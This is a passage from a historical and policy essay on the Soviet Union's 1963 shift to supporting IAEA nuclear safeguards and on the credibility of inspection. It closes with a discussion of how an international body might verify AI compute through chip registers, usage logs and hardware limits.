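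These exceptions weaken the argument without refuting it. Coe and Vaynman's argument requires that the superpowers stopped enough determined states to keep the others willing to comply, and the number of nuclear powers did stay far below what Kennedy feared. But if each superpower enforced the rule mainly when no more urgent interest stood in the way, as Nuti concludes, then it weighed its other rivalries as well as the burden of enforcement.

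Julia Macdonald, the forum's fourth reviewer, finds the argument convincing but points out that the model assumes a world with two superpowers. She asks whether rising powers such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's recent policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, assumes they could. It says superpower cooperation underpinned the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that nuclear cooperation would serve the interests of the United States, China and Russia. Three partners would find it harder than two to share the costs and to make sure none was cheating.

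The collusion argument has a more basic problem as an explanation of the June 1963 vote. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the Soviet Union began voting for safeguards before the two superpowers had agreed to hold back their allies. They write that "until well into the 1960s" each superpower still saw substantial advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. American policy in 1963 supports this. When Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the Multilateral Force at the meeting on 21 June, Bundy wanted to keep it as a bargaining point and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the allies were too deeply involved. Coe and Vaynman's data set cannot settle the matter either, because it covers failures to join or comply with the treaty, which did not exist until 1968.

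Roehrlich raises a related problem by asking how earlier cooperation, such as the creation of the IAEA and the 1963 test ban, fits into the story. The Soviet vote is another example. Perhaps the superpowers could agree on inspecting other countries' reactors earlier than on weapons because it required so little of them. Neither had to disappoint an ally that wanted the bomb, as both later had to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

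## How the explanations can be told apart

Each explanation implies a date by which Moscow should have changed course, and none of the dates fits perfectly.

| Explanation | When Moscow should have moved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | By 1958, when EURATOM took charge of inspection there, or after a later West German step towards a bomb | Moscow was still attacking safeguards in September 1962, and West Germany took no obvious step before the vote of June 1963 |
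| Détente | Soon after October 1962, and perhaps in the earlier thaw of 1959, with support fading when relations worsened | The vote came eight months after the Cuban crisis, but there was no public change in 1959, and support grew during the Vietnam War |
| China | In 1959 or 1960, when nuclear cooperation ended | The vote came about three years late |
| Shared superpower interest | Around 1966, when both governments agreed to restrain their allies | The vote came about three years early |

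Only détente fits the start of the Soviet turn, while fear of West Germany best explains the campaign of 1966 and 1967. Fischer looked for a single reason, but the vote and the later campaign may well have had different ones.

The thaw of 1959 is a test of the détente explanation. On 29 October and 1 November, a few weeks after Khrushchev's visit to the United States, Emelyanov discussed safeguards in New York with two physicists, John Cockcroft of Britain and Isidor Rabi of the United States. The British Embassy (1959) in Washington later wrote a note on the talks and attached Cockcroft's record. Emelyanov said that the Soviet Union accepted the principle of control and that its delegate had opposed only the system proposed that September. Some of his objections were narrow. For example, he disliked one member of the agency's staff and doubted that officials without access to secret data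 could set limits based on critical size, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction.

Better relations therefore made Emelyanov more accommodating in private, though the U-2 affair had ended the thaw by the time the General Conference voted in September 1960.

The same conversations suggest that the change in 1963 was smaller than Emelyanov's speeches make it look. He told Cockcroft that control was necessary only at plutonium separation plants and at diffusion plants, which enrich uranium. In his view, a power station needed no control unless the country that bought it also had a separation plant. Cockcroft had the impression that Emelyanov did not know India intended to build one. By September 1963 Bhabha was discussing India's plutonium plant openly at the General Conference, so Emelyanov could have voted to inspect large reactors that June without giving up his 1959 view.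 This is only a possibility, and it does not explain why he attacked the whole system in 1962, when India was already building the plant.

### The nuclear ministry and the Foreign Ministry

The only direct account of how Moscow made its policy comes from Timerbaev. He told Hooper and Rissanen that "Minatom", the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry, wanted to stop work on detailed safeguards rules, and that its officials thought Article XII of the Statute was enough. Minatom is a later name for what was then the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as well as its reactor fuel. The Foreign Ministry was more sympathetic to safeguards, and Gromyko refused to stop the work.

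Timerbaev places Gromyko's refusal before the 1963 decision. He said that after the refusal the Soviet Union took part in the work "in a not very active way", and that its real enthusiasm came in 1963 and 1964. Gromyko's ruling kept Soviet delegates in the negotiations, but they went on voting against the results. Somebody must have made a second decision, to vote in favour, which Timerbaev did not describe. PNNL's *A Conversation with Roland Timerbaev* notes that Gromyko was minister from 1957 to 1985, so a change of minister cannot explain the change in voting.

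Other sources offer little confirmation. Cockcroft came away thinking that Emelyanov had no power to act on safeguards, which fits the idea that someone above him decided but does not show which ministry it was. Gromyko certainly cared about the subject later, but the evidence for this concerns 1967 and 1968, not the early 1960s. According to Timerbaev, Gromyko read the coded telegrams from the treaty talks in Geneva himself, and told his son that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the second most important historical document of his career, after the United Nations Charter.

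There is also a hint that the nuclear ministry changed its mind or had to follow orders. In September 1966, Morokhov offered Seaborg inspection in Eastern Europe. Morokhov was a deputy minister of what the English translation of Timerbaev's book calls "mechanical engineering", which was probably the nuclear ministry. He told Seaborg that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons would take stricter safeguards than the IAEA then had.

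We therefore know of the quarrel between the ministries from only one witness, who spent 45 years in the foreign service and in whose account his own ministry was right. The account is still believable, because a ministry that built bombs had obvious reasons to dislike inspectors. If true, it counts slightly against the China explanation. The nuclear ministry's specialists had helped Beijing, so one might expect that ministry to have learned the lesson first, yet it resisted detailed rules. The other explanations all concern foreign policy, so a leading role for the Foreign Ministry fits each of them equally well.

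### What Moscow asked of its own customers

There is no sign that the Soviet Union made IAEA inspection a condition of its reactor exports in the years just after the vote. Timerbaev described the older conditions, a promise of peaceful use and the return of spent fuel, without saying that they ever changed. In a 1966 conversation with Seaborg, Morokhov treated inspection of Eastern Europe's reactors as something Moscow might arrange in future. Finland did receive Soviet fuel under IAEA safeguards, but according to the IAEA record, its delegate told the General Conference in 1963 that Finland could have used bilateral arrangements and had deliberately chosen the agency.

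Firm evidence that Moscow required safeguards on its nuclear exports appears only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty obliged its members to demand safeguards on nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. William Potter's *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* (1985) lists IAEA agreements covering Soviet supplies to India in 1977 and to Cuba in 1980. Moscow had given Cuba a very small reactor in 1969, before the exporting countries drew up their list of items requiring safeguards.

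The Indian case shows how new safeguards conditions still were to Soviet officials. In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India about 200 tons of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. It delivered 55 tons that year, before India had signed any safeguards agreement for the sale. The United States and Canada intervened, and further contracts followed only after India signed an agreement in November 1977. An American who took part in the discussions told Potter that the Soviet Foreign Ministry and the state committee for atomic energy had both at first missed three ways India could get around the safeguards. Officials who had been writing such conditions since 1963 would probably have noticed them.

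This conduct fits the German explanation best. If Moscow wanted inspectors in West Germany, it had no reason to send them to its own customers except as part of a trade, which Morokhov proposed. The conduct is also consistent with détente, since a government making a friendly gesture would naturally choose one that did not affect its own business, but it supports that explanation less strongly.

The China explanation is weak, because distrust of customers should have led Moscow to have them inspected first. Potter dates the Soviet Union's "stringent" export policy to 1958 and notes that Mao's apparent indifference to nuclear escalation during that summer's Taiwan crisis had sharpened Soviet fears. China may therefore have made Moscow more careful about its exports, but it would have done so five years before the vote and without the IAEA's help.

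A shared interest should have led both superpowers to set similar terms, so that neither could win customers by offering looser ones. Britain wanted this in 1959, and told Washington that it could not promise to keep its own safeguards policy unless all the leading suppliers, including the Soviet Union, were willing to forgo sizeable exports without safeguards. Emelyanov agreed that technical talks would be useful, preferably in Moscow. Seven years later the Soviet Union still had not adopted the Western terms. By 1977 the two superpowers were behaving much more as the theory predicts.

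Returning spent fuel, which contained the plutonium, may have reduced the need to inspect Soviet customers, but the rule requiring it was looser than Timerbaev remembered, at least in 1959. Emelyanov told Cockcroft that the Soviet Union was prepared to leave spent fuel in a country that had no separation plant. He expected most customers to return their fuel because separation plants were so expensive, not for security reasons.

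### Speeches, memoirs and cables

Emelyanov's speeches are the best evidence of when the Soviet public position changed, because the IAEA recorded them at the time. But they are poor evidence of why it changed. In the autumn of 1959, within weeks of a Soviet delegate's public attack on control, he was privately telling Western scientists that he accepted it.

The memoirs discuss motive, but they are less independent of each other than they look. Timerbaev had read Fischer's draft, and in his own book he thanks Fischer, Eklund, and the historians Astrid Forland and David Holloway for their help. No one has shown that Timerbaev took part in the 1963 decision in Vienna. A biographical note in the IAEA's *Personal Reflections* dates his work with the agency from the preparation of INFCIRC/66, which began in 1964.

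Timerbaev's emphasis also varied. In 2007 he ranked Germany above the Cuban missile crisis. Ten years later, in an interview with Khlopkov (2017) published as *Roland Timerbaev*, he said it was the crisis that had changed how leaders in Moscow and Washington thought about the urgency of nuclear arms control. Both statements can be true, since the later one concerns arms control in general.

He was evasive or forgetful about China. When Rissanen asked whether it had been a consideration, he promised to come back to the question, but later said only that Soviet negotiators in the summer of 1963 did not want the test ban treaty's withdrawal clause to point directly at China. He had not been at those talks. If he was right, Moscow was still careful about offending Beijing a month after the vote, which weakens the argument that the collapse of the alliance had freed Moscow to side with Washington.

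Goldschmidt's account deserves more weight than a secondhand anecdote usually would. He was the French governor on the Board for 23 years from 1957, so he probably heard Emelyanov explain the Soviet vote. But he and Fischer, the two men best placed to watch the change, disagreed about its cause. Neither could see the instructions Emelyanov received from Moscow.

American and British diplomatic reports were written at the time, but Soviet officials may have tailored what they said to their listeners. Cockcroft took Emelyanov's remarks in 1959 as the personal views of a man without authority. But the Foreign Office supposed that the Soviet government had known about Emelyanov's approach and was perhaps trying to find out Britain's basic attitude to safeguards. Morokhov's bargaining with Seaborg raises the same difficulty.

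### What the archives have yielded

Forland worked mainly in American and British records. She found that Western suppliers disputed for years how intrusive safeguards should be before they agreed on a common position. She also found that Kennedy administration officials argued from 1961 to 1963 over whether to persuade their customers to accept IAEA inspectors or force them to, and generally preferred persuasion. Her work suggests a motive that the usual explanations miss. By mid-1963 the United States was preparing to hand its own inspections to the IAEA, and a Soviet seat on the agency's Board would be worth more once the agency was inspecting American reactors abroad. But this is an inference from Western papers. For the Soviet Union's actual reasons, Forland refers readers to two pages of Fischer's history.

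Holloway, who studied the Soviet part in creating the IAEA, found that Moscow had started a civil nuclear programme before Eisenhower's 1953 speech and that the speech led it to do more. That helps explain why the Soviet Union joined the agency, but his study covers the years before the agency opened.

Elisabeth Roehrlich had the widest access to the IAEA's archive, which opened gradually, partly because of her work. She also interviewed former officials, including two directors general. Her book *Inspectors for Peace* found that the agency's promotion of nuclear technology and its inspections depended on each other, according to Melina Antonia Buns's review in *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024). States joined for technical help, and the large membership then gave safeguards their reach. Roehrlich also argues that the agency became a key arena for stopping the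 spread of nuclear weapons only after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. If so, Soviet leaders in 1963 may not have seen the agency as the powerful inspector it later became, and they may have given the vote little thought.

The agency's papers can show what Emelyanov said to the Board, and so test Goldschmidt's story, but any record of the reasons for his instructions would be in Moscow. Timerbaev wrote in 1999 that a significant proportion of the documents, in Russia and elsewhere, had yet to be declassified. Some have appeared since. In 2020, for the fiftieth anniversary of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Russian Foreign Ministry published records of Gromyko's conversations with American officials, which the Wilson Center has translated as *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966). Because the ministry chose these papers for the anniversary, it had little reason to include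 any about a quarrel over safeguards seven years before the treaty took effect.

The missing document is probably a decision of the Presidium, as the Politburo was called in 1963, together with the note in which the ministries argued for it. There is good reason to think such a decision exists. The Wilson Center's *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1968) shows that on 7 October 1968 the Politburo confirmed the Soviet delegation's instructions on a single American draft resolution about peaceful nuclear explosions at the IAEA's General Conference. If the leadership reviewed instructions that specific, it probably also approved the reversal on safeguards.

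The signatures on the note would show which ministries wanted the change. If its main argument was about EURATOM and West German reactors, Fischer would be right, and if it listed the vote alongside the hotline and the test ban, Goldschmidt would be right. It could also discuss only reactor sizes and India's objections to safeguards on equipment.

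## Whether superpower agreement made inspection credible

The effects of the Soviet vote are easier to study than the motives behind it. After 1963 both superpowers backed IAEA inspection, and the question is how much more credible this made it. Credible inspection requires four things: a legal right to enter the plants that matter, coverage of enough sites, methods good enough to detect a diversion, and acceptance by the governments being inspected. Acceptance matters because a state that resents inspection can refuse inspectors by name and slow down their work.

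Fischer thought the Soviet change let the Board extend the legal reach of safeguards promptly and also made them more accepted. Once both superpowers supported safeguards, he wrote, the system "gained in authority and legitimacy". However, the figures he then gives are numbers of sites, and an inspectorate can add sites without winning over their operators.

### How far inspection spread

At the end of June 1964, by Fischer's count, 36 reactors in 11 states were under IAEA safeguards agreements. Six years later the Board had approved agreements for 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors, two pilot reprocessing plants and two other fuel plants. The number of reactors had roughly doubled, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable because the later one could include agreements that the Board had approved but that were not yet in force. The agency's safeguards budget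 more than tripled, from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970.

The IAEA's safeguards operation was still small in 1970. Its budget was about $15,500 for each plant, and the total was less than 2 per cent of what the Oak Ridge laboratory had cost to run in 1961. Sigvard Eklund, the Director General, told the General Assembly in October 1963 that 50 power reactors were running in ten countries and 35 more were under construction, according to the United Nations' *1253rd Plenary Meeting* (1963). If all 35 were completed, the ten power reactors under IAEA agreements in 1970 would have been about 12 per cent of the 85, not counting any reactors started later. Many of the others were in states with nuclear weapons or in EURATOM countries, where IAEA inspectors could not go.

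The Soviet Union contributed little directly to the growth. The Board did not approve a model for NPT safeguards agreements until 1971, so the agreements in the 1970 count came through older routes: agency projects, voluntary offers, or two countries asking the IAEA to monitor a deal between them. The Soviet Union was not yet requiring its customers to accept IAEA inspection, so most of the new sites must have come from the customers of Western suppliers, above all the United States.

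### What the United States could demand

American agreements gave Washington a lot of bargaining power. Akiyama points out that they included the right to inspect, as well as rules on enriching or reprocessing the material and on sending it to a third country for reprocessing. Customers also needed fuel. Glenn Seaborg told the General Conference in September 1963 that Kennedy had raised the amount of uranium-235 set aside for other countries from 65,000 to 150,000 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1963).

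The United States decided to require IAEA inspection in every new or amended agreement except those with EURATOM, and Britain followed. Fischer writes that every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, while the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. But many of their agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American supplies, so they gave in.

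Reluctance was common among partners, but probably not universal. Norway and Denmark had agreed in 1960 to negotiate a transfer, and Austria's delegate told the 1963 Conference that his country intended to do the same, as the IAEA recorded. South Africa's delegate, Sole, said at the same Conference that recent bilateral negotiations gave no reason to believe the system could win the widespread practical support it needed. Soviet backing did not calm the fear of hostile inspectors, and it may have made that fear worse for America's allies.

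The pressure still worked. A government that wanted to keep buying from the United States had to start talking to the IAEA, whatever it thought of Soviet policy. According to the record of a mid-1960s hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the United States and six other countries had amended their agreements in the previous year to allow a transfer to the IAEA. The amendment under discussion extended Israel's agreement to April 1975 and provided for negotiations with the agency.

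Japan was different because it had asked for IAEA inspection in 1958. In 1961 Japan, the United States and Canada proposed consultations on the change. The United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the agreement on 23 September 1963. Fischer counts two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and critical facilities (experimental assemblies that run at almost no power). If the IAEA's total of 36 reactors in June 1964 included all of these, Japan accounted for more than a third.

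The agreement probably did not depend on the Soviet vote, although it came three months later. It took effect on 1 November 1963, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963), and the Board did not finally approve the extended rules until the following February. The text in the World and Japan Database (1963) repeats exemptions found in INFCIRC/26, including the one for mines. The agreement therefore seems to have rested on the 1961 rules, which Moscow had opposed.

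The agreement suspended American inspection rights over an item only while that item remained on the IAEA's inventory, so the United States could return to its own inspections if the new arrangement failed. This made the transfer easier to defend at home. It also meant that a customer had little to gain by obstructing the IAEA, since American inspectors might come back.

### What Soviet support added

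The United States could use its leverage to bring customers under IAEA inspection only one at a time, and only if the agency had suitable rules. For large power stations, this required the extension that Moscow had voted for. Seaborg explained that India and the United States would ask the IAEA to inspect Tarapur only after the agency had adopted an expanded system consistent with their own agreement, and that American safeguards would apply until then. Britain did not hand over its inspections in Japan, which covered the Tokai-Mura station, until September 1967. The text in the World and Japan Database (1967) bases the handover on INFCIRC/66 and the additions of 1966, all of which had Soviet support.

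The Western majority on the Board could have passed such rules without Moscow, as it had in 1961, though probably more slowly and over louder objections. The greater benefit of Soviet support was that nobody voted against INFCIRC/66. In 1960 a government that disliked inspection could point out that 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, had voted against the rules. By 1965 it could no longer dismiss them as a Western scheme. The sponsors of that year's General Conference resolution included Argentina, Brazil and the Congo, according to the IAEA, and the Congo already had a reactor under safeguards. The United States could threaten to withhold fuel from a critic of inspection, but only Moscow could withdraw the Soviet backing that critics had relied on.

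Three months after the Soviet Union voted to give inspectors more to do, not all of its allies were enthusiastic about safeguards yet. On 27 September 1963 Bulgaria's delegate said the agency could find more money for fellowships by substantially cutting its safeguards spending, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1964).

The clearest example of what the two superpowers could achieve together came in 1970, just after the NPT entered into force, when the Board set up a committee to draft a model safeguards agreement for the treaty's members. Some NATO governments had misgivings about letting Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, serve as a vice-chairman, but he chaired most of the work and Fischer says he did it outstandingly well. Forty-eight states took part, and the committee finished in eight months. The Board approved the resulting document,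 known as INFCIRC/153, in 1971.

The main dispute was over whether the IAEA would make its own measurements. Each state was to run a system of accounts for its nuclear material. Japan proposed that inspectors check only that the state was operating this system, without testing its results. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that the agency make "independent measurements and observations", and Japan and the EURATOM countries without nuclear weapons eventually accepted this.

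Without that right, an inspector could have done little more than read other people's accounts. American leverage alone might not have secured it, because the states resisting were America's allies and Washington had given way to EURATOM in 1958. Giving way again would have been much harder with Moscow arguing for the stricter version in the same negotiations.

### What inspectors could detect

Political support could not tell an inspector how much plutonium was in a tank. The IAEA spent the late 1960s learning how to account for material in a country with a large nuclear industry, where it moves between plants and changes form as it goes. Its experts settled on the "material balance area", a part of a plant for which inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. For each area they calculate:

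*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)*

Suppose an area starts with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 498 and ends with 40.5. The material unaccounted for is 1.5 kilograms, or 0.3 per cent of the amount received. It may be stuck in the pipes, it may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it to a weapons laboratory. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

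In August and September 1967 the IAEA tried out its accounting methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel from the Yankee power station through the plant. It was the agency's first inspection of a reprocessing plant and the first time its inspectors had stayed on site. Less than 0.3 per cent of the throughput was unaccounted for, a good result given that INFCIRC/26 seems to have allowed for measurement errors of about 4 per cent.

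But the test took place in a willing host's plant. In a large plant handling 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, even 0.3 per cent would be 6 kilograms, roughly what the Nagasaki bomb contained. The test also used ten inspectors for one batch of fuel, which was a lot for an agency with so little money.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany all helped to improve these methods by running experiments on safeguarding reprocessing plants. Fischer reports that many of the ideas in INFCIRC/153 came from the research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, the country Moscow most wanted inspected. The methods could have improved without Soviet support, but inspectors would have had fewer plants in which to use them.

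Accurate measurement did not help with material that the rules did not cover. Sole told the 1963 Conference that South Africa had applied the agency's provisions to all its sales of uranium for peaceful purposes. Fischer records that in 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the IAEA of deliveries to Israel of ten tonnes of uranium oxide, supplied without safeguards on a promise of peaceful use. Both accounts may be accurate, since INFCIRC/26 set its exemption for natural uranium at ten tonnes. Sole also argued that no system could be watertight and that the agency should aim for a reasonably effective deterrent. He was right about the first point, even if his government had an interest in selling uranium with fewer conditions.

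### The charge of unequal treatment

At the 1963 Conference, Tohamy, the United Arab Republic's delegate, complained that the extension of safeguards left the major powers free to make nuclear weapons. Homi Bhabha made the point more carefully the same day, saying that no peaceful state could object to international safeguards if they applied to everyone, but that the proposed system was "most effective with respect to those least capable of dangerous activities".

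Bhabha also proposed remedies. He wanted the IAEA to recognise EURATOM, so that projects involving EURATOM could come under the agency's safeguards by mutual agreement. He recalled that in 1956 India had suggested putting all enrichment and plutonium separation plants under international control, in which case nobody would need to inspect reactors or uranium. This plan would have concentrated inspection on the few plants that produce material for bombs, but it had no chance of acceptance because it would also have taken inspectors into the nuclear powers' weapons plants.

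Eklund gave the defenders' answer at the United Nations that October, saying that states receiving nuclear help could be sure the IAEA would apply its controls "impartially and uniformly" without impeding their civil programmes, while every other country gained a guarantee that nobody was diverting the help to weapons. This was a fair answer to a customer who feared that American inspectors might favour some countries, but it did not address the complaint from Tohamy and Bhabha that some states were not inspected at all.

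Japan's answer was better, partly because it came from a country under inspection. Its delegate in Vienna, Uchida, said that the agency's system could become an important factor in developing a universal system of verification if enough countries used it. Matsui, speaking for Japan at the United Nations, called it a solid basis for universal safeguards. On this view, unequal inspection was worth accepting because some country had to go first. But the argument relied on the nuclear powers to follow, and nothing obliged them to.

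The Soviet change of policy made the charge of inequality politically weaker but no less accurate. The Soviet Union had made that charge itself until 1963. It then joined the United States in voting for rules that neither had to obey, and the countries still complaining had less support. The NPT then formalized the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Board did make one small concession in 1971, when it agreed to limit the share of safeguards costs that fell on poorer countries.

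The grievance also limited the system's legal reach. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, though not all for the same reasons. At the end of 1995, the IAEA could inspect only certain plants in those three countries, under the older INFCIRC/66 rules. These states were among those where other governments had most reason to worry about nuclear weapons.

### EURATOM and Iraq

Even the wealthy countries that accepted the NPT negotiated over how they would be inspected. Japan and the five EURATOM states without nuclear weapons refused to ratify it until they knew exactly what inspection would involve. The EURATOM governments then seem to have told their negotiators to propose that EURATOM apply the treaty's safeguards itself, with the IAEA making only spot checks. According to Fischer, the IAEA's team did not know of these instructions when talks began. It could not accept the proposal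 because it had no basis in the treaty. After long and difficult negotiations, the two organisations agreed that each would apply its own safeguards. Japan insisted on almost identical treatment.

As a result, IAEA safeguards did not apply in most of Western Europe until 1978, ten years after the superpowers agreed on the treaty and 15 years after the Soviet vote in the Board. Washington and Moscow could not make the states concerned quickly ratify the obligation they had written into the treaty.

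The same states had also won limits on inspection in the committee of 1970, although the superpowers had pressed for wider access. In routine inspections, IAEA staff would normally check only nuclear material at places the state had declared, and only at "strategic points" agreed beforehand. The committee still let the Board call for a special inspection if it decided that one was urgent and essential, but the Board needed some reason to suspect a particular country and some idea of where to look.

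In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, even though it had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Routine inspections had missed the programme because they were designed to check what Iraq declared, and accurately accounting for nuclear material at declared sites could not reveal an undeclared plant.

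By then the two superpowers had backed IAEA inspection for almost three decades, so disagreement between them does not explain the failure. The agency lacked information. The superpowers had spy satellites and intelligence services, and in 1977 Moscow used its own information to warn Washington about the suspected South African test site. But inspectors had no routine way to use such sources, and the rules encouraged them to keep to declared sites.

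Fischer noticed that governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to limit the IAEA's role when things were going well and expand it after something had gone wrong. The discovery that Iraq had violated its NPT safeguards agreement, for example, led governments to strengthen safeguards. Some of the new measures had an early test in North Korea, the second country known to have violated its agreement.

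## What inspectors of AI compute could check

Like the IAEA in Iraq, a body that monitored AI compute would have to check what states declared and look for what they did not. On present evidence, finding hidden chips would again be the harder job.

No international body does either today. European Union regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. But such rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, which no government has an independent technical way to check (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

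### From chips to training runs

A monitor could count chips, the data centres that house them, or large training runs. A training run is the long calculation that turns data into an AI model. Its size is the number of operations it takes, an operation being one piece of arithmetic such as adding two numbers. Regulators care most about training runs, because more operations have usually meant a more capable model. Inspectors can only see chips and buildings, so they need a way to convert one into the other:

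*operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed used × seconds*

A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That was one of the levels at which a US order of 2023, since revoked, made cloud companies report a cluster. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the run might use 40 per cent of the cluster's speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

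Inspectors could also work backwards from the size of a run to the number of chips it needs. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 of these chips to finish in 90 days, or about 16,000 to finish in 180 days. Inspectors can therefore use a chip count to calculate the most computing an owner could have done in a given period. To learn what the owner actually did, they also need to know what the chips ran and for how long.

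### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly train a model together over a network. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. By comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

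A chip register would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every transfer until it was installed at a declared site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of this kind. Inspectors would visit the site, check the number of chips against the register and leave cameras to show that no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such visits immediately if they allowed access.

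Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in each reply would show the farthest the chip could be from that server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, so this method needs more secure chips than those now in use.

A register would have a large gap at the start, because companies have already sold millions of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If those chips matched the ones in the example,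 1 per cent of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

Epoch AI located the buildings that hold only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Informers could help find them, but a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

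*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips. With a register and regular visits, inspectors could tell that chips were missing from a declared site, but not where they had gone.

More hopefully, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a monitor able to follow every new chip would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock could not grow and would slowly become obsolete.

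### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need records of how they are used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an AI company could keep these records. For every job, the company would log the type of chip, the chip-hours used, when the job ran and who started it. For research jobs, it would also log the code and data. The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, separate work that makes AI more capable from other work, and estimate how long chips stood idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

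In the example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. The data centre has to account for nearly all of them in its log, as work or idle time. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The data centre passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A dishonest company could write a false log, so inspectors would need evidence from outside the log. They could rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on a separate computer and see whether the results matched. They could also measure electricity use, though power alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy from power, network traffic and chip activity. That result came from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator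 trying to disguise the work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to attach a device to every chip. Inspectors could later compare the recording with the declared work.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange while training a model together. Inspectors would need to check the equipment but not read any code. Limiting the connections this way probably requires only small changes to existing technology.

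The most direct method would be a tamper-proof meter on the chip to count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify their readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest.

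The methods that work today are mostly simple. Governments could begin with site visits, chip counts, cameras, billing records and rough checks of power use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology, although their effectiveness is uncertain. They also describe three technical methods: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters combined with reruns of computations. They expect a determined state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

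Greater access can make up for some of the missing technology. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require parties to accept continuous checks at declared clusters. According to its commentary, these would need cameras and inspectors on site as well as devices on the chips. The commentary cites American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. There is also some voluntary practice to build on. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

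### A threshold that keeps falling

Even perfect records would leave the problem of deciding how many operations are too many. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

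*capability = k × log(operations) + b*

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Their average for *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

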